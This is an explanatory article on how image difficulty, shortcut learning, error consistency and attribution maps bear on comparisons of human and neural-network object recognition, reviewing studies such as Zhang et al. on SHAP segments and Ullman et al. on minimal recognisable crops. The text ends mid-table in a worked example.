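# Image difficulty and the gap between human and machine recognition

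## What difficulty, evidence and shortcuts mean in image recognition

Image recognition is the task of naming what a picture shows. An image classifier does a restricted version of this task, assigning each image one label from a fixed list. The best-known list, from a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, has 1,000 entries, many as narrow as a single breed of dog. Experiments that compare classifiers with people often group these into sixteen everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair, because few participants could work with the full list. Training adjusts a classifier on labelled examples until its answers mostly match the labels. Because nobody specifies the rule for getting from pixels to a label, researchers have to work out afterwards what rule the classifier learned.

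Most models in this field belong to one of three families. A convolutional network (CNN) builds its answer from filters that each cover a small neighbourhood of the image. A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. A vision-language model (VLM) learns from images and text together, and either matches images to text or answers questions about images. A VLM may process images with a CNN or a transformer, so the name describes the training more than the architecture.

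People and classifiers score about the same on clear photographs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) report in *Beyond accuracy* that both were about 96% correct when sorting ordinary ImageNet pictures into sixteen categories. Similar scores don't show whether people and classifiers rely on the same evidence. Evidence here means the parts or properties of an image that an answer depends on, such as particular regions, the object's shape, its texture or the background.

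### Hard for people, hard for machines, or merely degraded

Human difficulty is how hard an image is for people, and different ways of measuring it can give different results. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of people who name the object correctly. *How hard can it be?* (2017) instead measures how long a person needs to decide whether a photograph contains an object of a given class, such as a dog. Experiments can also limit how long the image stays on the screen. According to *What takes the brain so long* (2020), people recognise a picture of a whole object after 50 milliseconds but need far longer to do equally well on crops that are barely large enough to recognise. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) measures disagreement, scoring each image by the entropy of about 50 human judgments, which is zero when everyone chooses the same label and rises as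 the choices split. Images that divide people also tend to slow them down, with a strong rank correlation of 0.565, but many images are slow to recognise without being divisive.

Machine difficulty is how hard an image is for models. Researchers measure it by a model's confidence or by how many models in a set classify the image correctly. Using the second method, *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) found that all the models it compared correctly classified the same 46.0% of the ImageNet test photographs and all failed on another 11.5%, label errors aside. Photographs in these two groups can't show how one model differs from another.

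The two kinds of difficulty are only loosely related. In the 2026 work on disagreement, a network's processing time on an image correlated with human disagreement at just 0.156. Processing time also tracked properties that slow people down even when they agree on the label, so the overlap is larger than that figure suggests. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) reports no clear correlation between human and model uncertainty, although training on labels that reflected human uncertainty brought the two somewhat closer.

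Physical degradation is the removal or masking of information in an image by blur, noise, reduced contrast or a similar change. It is measured by the setting of the filter, which is a poor guide to difficulty. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, examined 65 combinations of distortion type and strength and found 7 in which human accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy on clean pictures. A sharp picture can also be hard to recognize. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes an experiment that flashed rotated objects for 40 or 150 milliseconds, with no blur or noise on the object itself, and then showed the same pictures again without a time limit. With about two seconds per picture, people found the task very easy.

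People and classifiers can find different images difficult because they may rely on different evidence. Any adult can immediately name the animal in a clear, well-lit photograph of a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that classifiers can get it wrong because the cows in their training photographs mostly stood on grass. If a photograph of a cow in a green field is blurred until the animal is a brown smudge, a person hesitates, but a classifier that relies on the green of the field might still answer "cow" with almost as much confidence as before.

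### Shortcuts, and why ordinary images hide them

Relying on the grass is a shortcut, which Geirhos and colleagues define as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but does not carry over to harder tests. A shortcut passes the usual test, which consists of new images from the same source as the training images, and fails only on images that differ from them in some systematic way. This distinguishes it from a rule that fails everywhere and from one that memorises the training images and fails on new ones.

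In a toy experiment, the researchers trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task. The network could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three rules give the same answers on new pictures with the same arrangement, so no number of such pictures can reveal which one the network uses. When the researchers put the shapes in new positions, performance fell to guessing, which showed that the network had learned position. The researchers expected it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the property that mattered. They add that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because its design prevents it from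 using position in this way. The shortcuts a model can take therefore depend partly on its architecture.

Hard images are worth studying because the cues in ordinary photographs coincide. In an ordinary picture of a cow, the outline, the texture of the hide and the pasture in the background all indicate "cow", so a rule based on any one of them, or any mixture, gives that answer. A person and a classifier could therefore agree on a thousand such pictures while using entirely different evidence. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter needs pictures in which the cues no longer coincide. Cropping removes the background, and blur removes fine texture before it removes the outline. A more drastic method is to set the cues against each other, as in the much-discussed pictures that combine a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. Difficulty alone is not enough, because a distortion that weakened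 every cue equally would make the picture harder without revealing which cue the answer depended on.

The word "shortcut" still has no settled formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, distinguish three lines of work. The first follows Geirhos and colleagues and looks at failure on systematically different data. The second is causal and counts any feature whose correlation with the label is not causal. The third starts from robustness and counts any feature that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the image can overturn. Their own proposal compares two features at a time. For example, when a model has to sort coloured handwritten digits, colour is the suspected shortcut. The comparison uses pairs of images that show the same digit class in different colours, and pairs that show different digit classes in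 the same colour. A model that relies only on colour wrongly separates every pair of the first kind and wrongly groups every pair of the second, which gives it a shortcut bias of 1, compared with 0 for a model that relies only on digit class.

This definition usefully quantifies reliance on a shortcut. But wherever a fully correct feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong provably has some shortcut relative to it. Every error then implies a shortcut, so the term can't distinguish one cause of failure from another. The older, looser definition is more useful for that purpose. It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on ordinary test images but fails when the cue it relies on is missing or misleading.

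### Other reasons for a failure

A picture may be hard to recognize because the necessary information is gone. In 11 of the 65 conditions that Xu and colleagues examined, people did not score significantly above chance. A classifier that fails on those pictures may be using the same cues that people use, and failing because they are missing.

A classifier may also fail on a distorted image because the distortion is unfamiliar. People see through fog, dusk and dirty windows all their lives, but a classifier trained on clean photographs has had no similar exposure. Its errors under noise might then reflect a lack of relevant training data more than dependence on a wrong cue. This distinction is contested, since Geirhos and colleagues list sensitivity to blur and noise among the symptoms of shortcut learning. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that the large web image collections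 used to train newer models already contain blur, noise and compression damage, so a good score on such pictures may owe more to exposure than to a better rule. The paper therefore introduces six artificial distortions that hardly occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures. On these, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, which is evidence against the common assumption that people always cope better with the unfamiliar.

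A third possibility is that the label is at fault, either because it is wrong or because the picture doesn't show enough to decide between classes on the list. In earlier work, a panel of experts sorted a large vision transformer's ImageNet errors by explanation, such as confusion between two very similar classes. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) used a program to do the same sorting. Of the 378 errors the experts had explained, the program classified 62 as plain model failures. For the other 316, it chose the same explanation as the experts 73.1% of the time. The program and the experts thus agreed broadly, though not closely, on which errors were excusable.

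Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology, recommending that researchers not credit a model with a higher ability when a shortcut can explain its success. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, urge caution about failures. Two systems with similar abilities may score differently because the test suits one of them better, for instance in viewing time or prior experience. Until the experimenter has dealt with these alternative explanations, both success on easy images and failure on hard ones are weak evidence about whether a model uses a human-like rule.

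### Finding out what an answer depends on

One way to study the evidence behind an answer is to identify which regions of the image mattered. Researchers ask people which parts they used, and apply to the model an attribution method, which scores how much each part of the image contributed to its answer. The usual output is a heatmap laid over the picture. This shows where the evidence is but not what it is, so a bright patch on a cow's flank could mean that the model used the texture of the hide or the outline of the body. The heatmap itself may also be unreliable. Geirhos and colleagues note in *Beyond accuracy* that later work found some visualisation methods misleading.

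The other approach is to study behaviour. Researchers alter an image and see whether the answer changes, or they collect answers to many images and compare who gets which ones wrong. An experiment by Funke and colleagues benefited from using both approaches. They trained a CNN called ResNet-50 to tell whether the main line in a picture formed a closed loop. The pictures were drawn in straight black lines on grey, with short stray lines as distractors. The network reached 99.95% accuracy, and people reached 88% on similar pictures in a different format. These scores alone do not show that the network had learned what a closed line is.

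The researchers then tested the network on 15 variations without further training. It coped with curved outlines and additional corners, but its accuracy fell almost to chance on several sets with a different line width or colour, changes that should give a person no trouble. To find out what rule the network might be using, they trained a second network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so could not follow a line around the picture. It still scored close to 90%. Its heatmaps suggested that it detected open outlines by finding a short edge with a loose end. Open outlines often had one, whereas the stray lines in the training pictures were all too long to produce one.

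The patch network appears to have used the loose ends as a shortcut, but ResNet-50 did not depend heavily on them. When the stray lines included shorter segments, which obscured this clue, the patch network failed while ResNet-50 still performed well. The heatmap had led to a good hypothesis about the patch network, but only the altered pictures showed that it did not hold for ResNet-50.

### Error consistency

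Comparing errors requires a measure that does not simply reward two observers for both being good. Suppose two observers, human or machine, answer the same images with accuracies p1 and p2. Count them as agreeing on an image when both are right or both are wrong, whatever labels they chose. Observers with nothing in common will still agree on many images by chance:

expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

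Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond this, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means that the two err on exactly the same images, 0 means that their errors overlap only as much as chance would produce, and negative values mean that they overlap less than chance would produce.

An invented example shows why easy images are a weak basis for the measure. Suppose two observers each get 95% of 1,000 images right, so each makes 50 errors. They would share 2.5 errors by chance, but suppose they share 10. Both are then right on 910 images and both wrong on 10, so the observed agreement is 0.920, the expected agreement is 0.905, and κ is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. If the images were harder and each observer got only 60% right, each would make 400 errors. They would then share 160 errors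 by chance, and about 198 at the same κ.

| | Easy images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each observer | 95% | 60% |
| Errors by each observer | 50 | 400 |
| Shared errors expected by chance | 2.5 | 160 |
| Shared errors observed | 10 | about 198 |
| κ | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| κ with five fewer shared errors | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The whole result on the easy set depends on seven or eight images. With five fewer shared errors and the same accuracies, κ would fall by two thirds on the easy set but barely change on the hard set. Wrong labels add to the problem, because the calculation counts a shared error when both observers correctly name an object whose official label is wrong. A handful of mislabelled photographs could therefore account for most of the apparent consistency on the easy set.

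Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) studied this instability by simulation in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval around κ spanned about 0.2, and it was wider for observers who were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. They advise at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy near 75% and not above 90%. They also interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the proportion of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. The pairs in the example behave as if one observer copied the other on about one image in six.

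This reading fails when the accuracies differ. If one observer is 95% accurate and another is 60% accurate, κ reaches only 0.15 even when the weaker observer also gets wrong every image that the better one does. An observer who makes no errors has a κ of 0 with any observer who makes some. A low κ between a person and a much stronger or weaker model may therefore reflect only the difference in accuracy.

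### The same wrong label, and the human ceiling

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answers observers give. If one observer calls a bear a cat and another calls it a book, κ counts this as agreement. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) introduced misclassification agreement in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*. It measures how often two observers give the same label when both are wrong. The paper compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option probably share a misunderstanding or were both misled by an ambiguous question.

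The calculation has the same form as κ but uses only the images that both observers got wrong. Suppose the two observers gave the same wrong label on 79 (40%) of the 198 shared errors in the example. If each spreads its wrong answers evenly over sixteen categories, they would match by chance on one in sixteen, or about 6%. Misclassification agreement is then (0.40 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), roughly 0.36. On the easy set, the calculation would use ten images.

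Both measures are hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. Geirhos and colleagues argue in *Beyond accuracy* that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies, since different procedures can produce identical output, as two methods of sorting a list do. They also argue that a κ of zero shows that the strategies differ, but this is true only if errors are systematic. If people's errors came from random slips of attention, two people who recognised objects in exactly the same way would also have a κ near zero.

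The remedy is to measure how well people agree with one another and judge the model against that figure, called the human ceiling, instead of against 1. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, agreement was about 0.33 between people and 0.07 between people and a standard CNN. A model could in principle exceed the ceiling if it captured what most people do, because it could then agree with individuals better than they agree with each other. The ceiling also depends on difficulty. Xu and colleagues found that people's agreement about errors drops sharply once distortion has pushed their accuracy down to chance. On such pictures, a model's failure to match people is not evidence that it works differently.

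## People and networks choosing the parts of an image that matter

In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) compared the parts of an image that matter to people with those that matter to networks, separately for easy and difficult images. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether difficulty changes the evidence that people and networks rely on.

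The study used 300 ImageNet photographs, six from each of 50 classes. Three researchers picked the classes from the list of class names, leaving out any that were unfamiliar, ambiguous ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine) or a subtype of another class. A program divided each photograph into 50 segments by grouping similar neighbouring pixels, so the borders follow the outlines of objects better than a grid would.

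Workers on a crowdsourcing platform saw a segmented photograph and its label, and clicked the segments that helped them identify the object, most important first. The instructions encouraged them to include segments from the surroundings. Five people ranked the segments of each image, and their rankings agreed fairly well, at 0.7 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The researchers merged the five rankings into one and put the segments that nobody had clicked at the end, in random order.

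All three networks were CNNs trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. VGG19 is the oldest and has the most adjustable parameters, about 144 million. Inception-V3 has 24 million, and Inception-ResNet-V2 has 56 million and many more layers than the others. Zhang and colleagues used an attribution method called SHAP to rank the segments for each network.

### How SHAP scores a segment

SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are the segments, and the payoff is the network's score for a label. Let v(S) be that score when only the segments in the set S are visible. With n segments in all, the value of segment i is

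φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the amount that segment i adds once S is visible. The first is the share of all possible orders of uncovering the picture in which exactly the segments in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average contribution of a segment over all the orders in which one could reveal the picture.

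Suppose a picture has just two segments, a piece of cloth and a face. The network's score for "kimono" is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.6 with only the cloth visible, 0.2 with only the face visible and 0.9 with both visible. The cloth adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and 0.7 if it is revealed second, so its value is the average, 0.6. The face adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the scores for the hidden and complete pictures. The face gets more credit than the 0.1 it adds on its own because it raises the score more when the cloth is already visible.

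Fifty segments have more than a quadrillion subsets, so SHAP has to estimate these values. It compares a network's internal activity on the image with its expected activity, then propagates the differences through the network to get a value for each segment. A positive value means the segment raised the score for the label. For each network, about 18 of the 50 segments on average had a positive value on easy images and about 17 on difficult ones. People selected about as many.

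### Overlap on easy and difficult images

Zhang and colleagues then measured how well each network's ranking matched the human one.

| Network | Overlap in top five, easy | Overlap in top five, difficult | Rank correlation, easy | Rank correlation, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Inception-ResNet | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| VGG | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

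The rank correlation is a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the list; it is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The overlap is harder to interpret because the paper calls it precision at five but never defines it. Precision at five normally means the share of the network's five highest segments that belong to some reference set. A random ranking would score 0.10 if that set were the five segments that people ranked highest, and about 0.36 if it were all the segments people selected.

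The numbers fit the larger set better. When Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to ten segments, Inception's figure on easy images fell from 0.89 to 0.77, whereas the overlap between two top-k lists would normally grow as the lists get longer. On that reading, VGG's 0.43 would be only a little better than chance, consistent with its rank correlation of zero. Inception's 0.89 would mean that its top segments were nearly always inside the area people had marked, though in a rather different order.

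Inception and Inception-ResNet matched people less closely on difficult images. Their overlap with people's choices fell by 0.06, and their rank correlations fell by a quarter to a third. The choice of network mattered much more, since VGG's ranking was unrelated to the human ranking even on easy images.

It is also unclear whether the networks cause the drop. Zhang and colleagues report only one figure for agreement between workers, covering all images. If workers agreed less about the difficult images, the merged human ranking would be noisier for those images, and any network would match it less well. Separate human ceilings for easy and difficult images would have settled this.

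### Guessing the object from a few segments

In a second task, 309 other workers saw the photographs revealed segment by segment, in either the order people had produced or the order for one of the networks. They started with one visible segment, could type up to three guesses after each new one, and earned a small bonus for needing the fewest segments. Once half of the picture was visible, the whole picture appeared for a last attempt. The table counts the images on which workers needed fewer segments with the network's order and those on which they needed fewer with the human order.

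| Network | Easy: network's order faster | Easy: human order faster | Difficult: network's order faster | Difficult: human order faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-ResNet | 104 | 73 | 26 | 25 |
| Inception | 81 | 101 | 31 | 25 |
| VGG | 72 | 109 | 42 | 18 |

Matching the human ranking more closely evidently did not make an order more useful to people. Inception's order was the closest match, yet it lost to the human order on easy images by 31 to 25, a gap chance could easily produce. VGG's order was unrelated to the human ranking, yet it won on difficult images by 42 to 18. If the two orders were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about three times in a thousand, so chance is a poor explanation.

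The orders also helped at different stages. Within the first five segments, workers recognised 62 images with Inception-ResNet's order, 33 with the human order, 21 with Inception's and 16 with VGG's. By the end, VGG's order had led to the most correct guesses, 244 of 300, and the human order to the fewest, 217.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to context. In a photograph of women in kimonos, people ranked segments of the garments highest, while the networks' top five also included faces and hands. A patch of patterned cloth could belong to a curtain or a cushion, but next to a face it is clearly clothing. Context doesn't always help. For a boathouse, people mostly ranked parts of the building first, while the networks' top segments included sky, river and grass. The human order worked better here because sky and grass are compatible with too many other labels.

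Zhang and colleagues conclude that people do not always pick the most informative segments, though they acknowledge that different instructions might have changed the rankings. The conclusion holds for the guessing game, but the people who ranked the segments already knew the label. The cloth is the natural choice for someone who has to point out a kimono, but someone who doesn't know the label needs segments that rule out alternatives. The result is therefore weak evidence about which parts people use to recognise a kimono.

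### What "difficult" meant

All three networks classified all 300 photographs correctly, so the "difficult" images were difficult for people who saw fragments, not for the networks. The experiment therefore can't show whether the evidence a network uses differs more from the evidence people use when the network makes an error. Zhang and colleagues left the comparison of shared errors to future work.

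The paper also describes its difficulty measure in two incompatible ways. After each image, workers rated on a five-point scale how hard it had been to identify the object. The definition says that an image's difficulty is the lowest of the median ratings for each order of segments. The worked example that follows instead uses the number of segments workers needed, and takes the lowest value across the three networks, leaving out the human order.

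On either description, an image counts as easy if a single order made it easy. With Inception-ResNet's order, workers typically recognised a picture of a coil after two segments, while they needed more than 20 with every other order. Under the worked example's rule, that one result would be enough to class the coil as easy. If one order is often the only quick one, the easy group will therefore include the images on which it won. Inception-ResNet's order was the quickest of the four, so some of its 104 to 73 lead in the head-to-head comparison may come from how the images were sorted.

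VGG's success on difficult images may also have a mundane cause. People selected about 17 segments per difficult image, and the remaining segments followed in random order. The same happened with Inception and Inception-ResNet once their SHAP scores ran out, whereas VGG had scores for nearly all 50 segments. Workers needed around 15 segments on average to recognise a difficult image, so many of their guesses must have come after the other orders became random, when only VGG's was still informative. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as a reason for VGG's high total, and it applies most strongly to the images on which VGG's order won.

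This problem has less effect on the comparison between the human order and Inception-ResNet's on difficult images, because both orders ended in a random stretch. That comparison was a tie. This evidence suggests that the two better-matched networks matched people slightly less closely on difficult images, but it shows no consistent change in whether people or these networks found the more informative parts.

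### When an image has no single important region

In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) tested 25 people on 60 scenes and found that how much people agree about regions varies with the kind of picture. Some scenes contained one decisive object, a lighthouse or a windmill. Others were rooms (offices and dining rooms), which people recognise from several objects together, or landscapes (deserts and wheat fields), in which no particular spot matters. The researchers recorded where people looked while categorising a scene, where they looked when asked to fixate the relevant areas, and what they outlined with a mouse.

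The researchers used Grad-CAM for the network, a CNN called ResNet-152. This attribution method weights each feature map in the last convolutional layer by its influence on the score for a label, then combines them into one coarse heatmap. The researchers kept the top 5% of the area of every map and measured how much these regions overlapped between two maps.

| | Objects | Rooms | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
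| Overlap between people and network | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Overlap between the human tasks | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The match between people and the network fell steeply from objects to landscapes, but so did the match between different ways of measuring human attention. The network's overlap with people was about 70% of the overlap between human tasks for objects, 59% for rooms and 37% for landscapes. A real decline seems to remain after this correction, but the correction is rough because the human figures compare the same group of people across tasks, not one person with another.

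The decline also depends on the measure. When Müller and colleagues correlated the complete graded maps instead of the top 5%, the type of image made no significant difference. The peaks of attention matched less closely on landscapes, but the overall distributions matched about as well as on other images.

Their drawings bear on whether people ignore context. In the offices and dining rooms, all participants' outlined areas together covered 74% of the image, while the areas people looked at spontaneously covered 18%. Müller and colleagues suggest that ordering small segments by relevance pushes people to begin with the parts of the object, whereas free drawing lets them include the surroundings. If so, Zhang and colleagues' procedure partly explains the preference for the object that they observed. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of what matters, because people tend to look at the middle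 of a picture and at faces, whether or not these help with the task, and can often categorise a scene before moving their eyes.

Human and network maps also mean different things. A person sees sharply only in a small area and must move their eyes to inspect the rest, whereas a CNN processes the whole image. Müller and colleagues point out that a blank area on a CNN's heatmap shows only that the area did not contribute to the score. They always computed the heatmap for the correct label, even when the network had chosen another. If the network mistook a lighthouse for an oil rig, the heatmap showed the evidence for "lighthouse" rather than what led to the mistake.

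In some models, part of the selection is visible without a separate attribution method. For *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) trained four VLMs to write captions. Each combined an image encoder (a CNN or a vision transformer) with a text generator (a transformer or an LSTM, an older recurrent design). As the model produces each word, its attention weights determine how much it draws on each of 196 image patches. The researchers compared these weights with where 49 people looked in 200 photographs.

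The models with an LSTM reached 81–89% of the human ceiling, and those with a transformer as text generator reached 47–74%. That ceiling, the correlation between two people, was only about 0.25 to 0.27. The LSTM models' attention was spread thinly over the image and changed little with the task. When one group of people described the scene and another said what a person in it was paying attention to, the two groups' gaze maps had a correlation of 0.66. The correlation between the models' attention maps for the two tasks was about 0.75 with an LSTM and about 0.35 with a transformer. A broad, nearly fixed map can apparently score well by covering most of the places where people might look, even though it does not shift with the task as human gaze does.

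### Whether better networks use more human-like regions

Zhang and colleagues also claim that networks whose chosen regions resemble people's tend to generalise better. Their evidence is that VGG had both the lowest ImageNet accuracy and the poorest match with people. The pattern is uncertain for the other two networks because the paper's results list Inception at 80% and Inception-ResNet at 79%, but its description of the networks gives 78.8% and 82.2%, which reverses their order. These two networks also have related designs. The claim therefore rests on little more than the contrast between them and VGG. It also relies on accuracy for ordinary test photographs, which a network can improve by learning shortcuts as well as sound rules.

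In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks and found the opposite trend. Their maps of the image parts that matter to people came from two online games in which a player uncovers the parts of an image that a partner needs to recognise it. In Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, the partner is another person. In ClickMe, which covers almost 200,000, the partner is a network. For each network they tested, they computed how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the output. They correlated this gradient map with the human map, then divided the result by the correlation between maps from two halves of the human participants, which was 0.66.

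The CNN DenseNet121 had the best match, at 38% of this ceiling. Among more accurate networks, the match declined as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate network at 85.8%, reached 22% of the ceiling, no better than a network with 63% accuracy. People had mostly marked the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks relied more on the surroundings. The trend was similar with the maps from Clicktionary.

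A further control suggests that some of these matches mean little. Objects tend to be in the middle of photographs, so the human maps are biased towards the centre. Fel and colleagues averaged the human maps into a single map and compared it with the human map for each image. The average map, which does not depend on the content of the picture, matched the human maps at least as well as half of the 84 networks did.

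*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which gives further results for this comparison, reports that the trade-off persisted after the researchers shrank the maps by a factor of 16. Shrinking the maps smooths away the speckle that pixel gradients often have, so noise in the newer networks' maps does not fully explain the trade-off.

A later comparison partly reconciles the two findings. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found the closest match to people in a ResNet50 whose training images included tiny changes chosen to cause errors (adversarial training). The match dropped sharply among more accurate networks. If the match first improves with accuracy and then worsens, a comparison of a few older networks can show only the improvement. The methods also differ. SHAP scores for 50 segments are coarse, so a network gets full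 credit for relying on any part of the right segment, while a pixel map has to match much more finely.

The reason the match worsens is less clear. Linsley and colleagues point to background textures, watermarks and other features that people consider unimportant. Fel and colleagues consider whether recent networks have surpassed people by using good evidence that people overlook, or whether they exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain errors. Either could lower the correlation with human maps, so the decline alone does not show that accurate networks rely more on shortcuts.

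The goal of training also seems to matter. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of one design on the same images while varying the balance between predicting the label and modeling which images are likely to occur. The networks matched ClickMe maps best with a mixture of the two goals and less well with either alone. Because architecture, size and data stayed the same, this result isolates the effect of the goal better than a comparison of published networks can.

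### Training a network on human maps

Fel and colleagues also propose a remedy, the neural harmonizer, which adds the human maps to training. Ordinary training minimises a classification loss, a number that grows as the network's answers depart from the labels. The harmonizer adds a penalty for the difference between the network's gradient map and the human map:

total loss = classification loss + λ · Σ (network map − human map)² + a penalty on large parameters

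The sum covers several versions of the maps, from fine to coarse, so the network has to match the general area as well as the details. Before comparing the maps, the procedure puts both on a common scale and keeps only their above-average parts. The number λ sets how much the match counts relative to the labels.

With this method, a vision transformer's match with ClickMe maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the ceiling, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. Two of the three CNNs trained this way improved similarly. For the third, EfficientNetB0, the match rose considerably but accuracy barely changed. The trade-off is evidently avoidable, since a network's accuracy and its match with human maps can improve together.

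This training partly guarantees a better match, because it optimises the same kind of map that the test measures. Fel and colleagues therefore added a behavioural test. They masked 200 pictures to leave between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and gave 199 people 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture showed an animal. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the visible share much as people's did, although its training had not included this task. The ordinary transformer used the visible parts less efficiently, so the test is better evidence than the maps that the training changed the decision rule.

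In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and gave the networks a known shortcut. Depending on the version, the shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image, and it accompanied the correct label in up to 95% of training pictures. They penalised some networks when their gradient maps highlighted areas outside the garment, and trained others on additional pictures that showed only the garment.

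The penalties on the attribution maps moved up to 14 percentage points more of the attribution onto the garment, on average. When the researchers broke the link between shortcut and label, networks trained with the penalties gained at most 1.6 points in average accuracy over ordinary training. Training on garment-only pictures improved the maps less but raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best for the square and for backgrounds strongly linked to the label, which can be removed without changing the garment, and less well for the tint.

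Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish between a heatmap's plausibility and its fidelity, which are easy to confuse when the map looks good. Plausibility is agreement with the regions that people consider relevant. Fidelity is agreement with the model's actual behaviour, which they tested by altering the highest-ranked parts of an image first and checking whether the output changed early and strongly. If a network relies on a coloured square instead of the garment in the image, a map that highlights the square is implausible but has high fidelity. In one case, a combination of training methods made a network more accurate and moved its maps towards the garment, but the maps changed more than the network's behaviour did, and their fidelity fell for all six attribution methods tested, including SHAP.

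Inception's overlap of 0.89 with people measures plausibility in this sense. Testing fidelity would have required hiding or revealing segments and recording the network's answers, as minimal-crop experiments do with whole regions. Zhang and colleagues revealed the segments only to people, so they did not test whether Inception could recognise a kimono from the five segments that SHAP ranked highest for it.

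## How small a crop people and networks can still recognise

Taking parts of a picture away and checking whether people can still name the object is a more direct way to learn which parts matter than asking them. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) used this approach to find the smallest pieces of a photograph that people recognise, and also gave the pieces to computer models.

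Ullman and colleagues started with ten greyscale pictures of objects such as an eagle, a ship and a pair of glasses. They made five reduced versions of each picture. Four were crops, each about 20% smaller and taken from a different corner, and the fifth kept the whole view at 20% lower resolution. If at least half of the people who saw a version could name the object, the researchers reduced that version in the same five ways and tested the results on other people. Each branch of the search ended at a minimal recognisable image, which is a patch that people recognised but whose five reduced versions all fell below 50%. About 14,000 online participants viewed 3,553 patches without a time limit. Each participant saw only one patch from any picture, so nobody could recognise a fragment by remembering a larger one.

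### The recognition gap

The recognition gap measures how abruptly recognition fails at the end of a branch. It is the share of people who name the smallest recognisable crop minus the share who name its largest unrecognisable descendant. If 90% of people recognise the first and 20% the second, the gap is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

The average gap was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the algorithms on the same crops. The algorithms were one deep CNN and four older methods, including HMAX, a model of the visual cortex.

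The human figure depends on how one calculates it. Ullman and colleagues' project page gives an average gap of 0.57 between each minimal image and the descendant that people recognised least often. Funke and colleagues learned from Ullman's group that the higher average covered only minimal images with a recognition rate above 65% and descendants with a rate below 20%, so no pair it included could have a gap smaller than 0.45. But even 0.57 is a large drop for a 20% reduction.

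Ullman and colleagues reasoned that a complete picture contains redundant features, so losing one makes little difference. In a minimal image, every remaining feature is essential, so a sharp drop in recognition when one is lost reveals a feature that people need. The models showed no comparable drop and were worse than people at recognising the minimal images. The researchers inferred that people use features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models lack.

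They suspect that feedback in the brain is involved. On this account, a rough first impression suggests a few candidate objects, and the brain then checks the image for details specific to each one. *What takes the brain so long* reports long viewing times for such crops, which would fit this idea, but the recognition gap itself is not evidence for it.

### Crops selected by human failure

Funke and colleagues objected to how the experiment selected its crops. Every pair consisted of a crop that people could recognise and a slightly smaller one that they could not. This guaranteed a gap in human recognition between the two crops, but the procedure did not ensure that a model's limit would fall at the same point.

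An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a person and a network both lose an object abruptly as the crop shrinks, but at different sizes:

| Side of the crop in pixels | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's recognition rate | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
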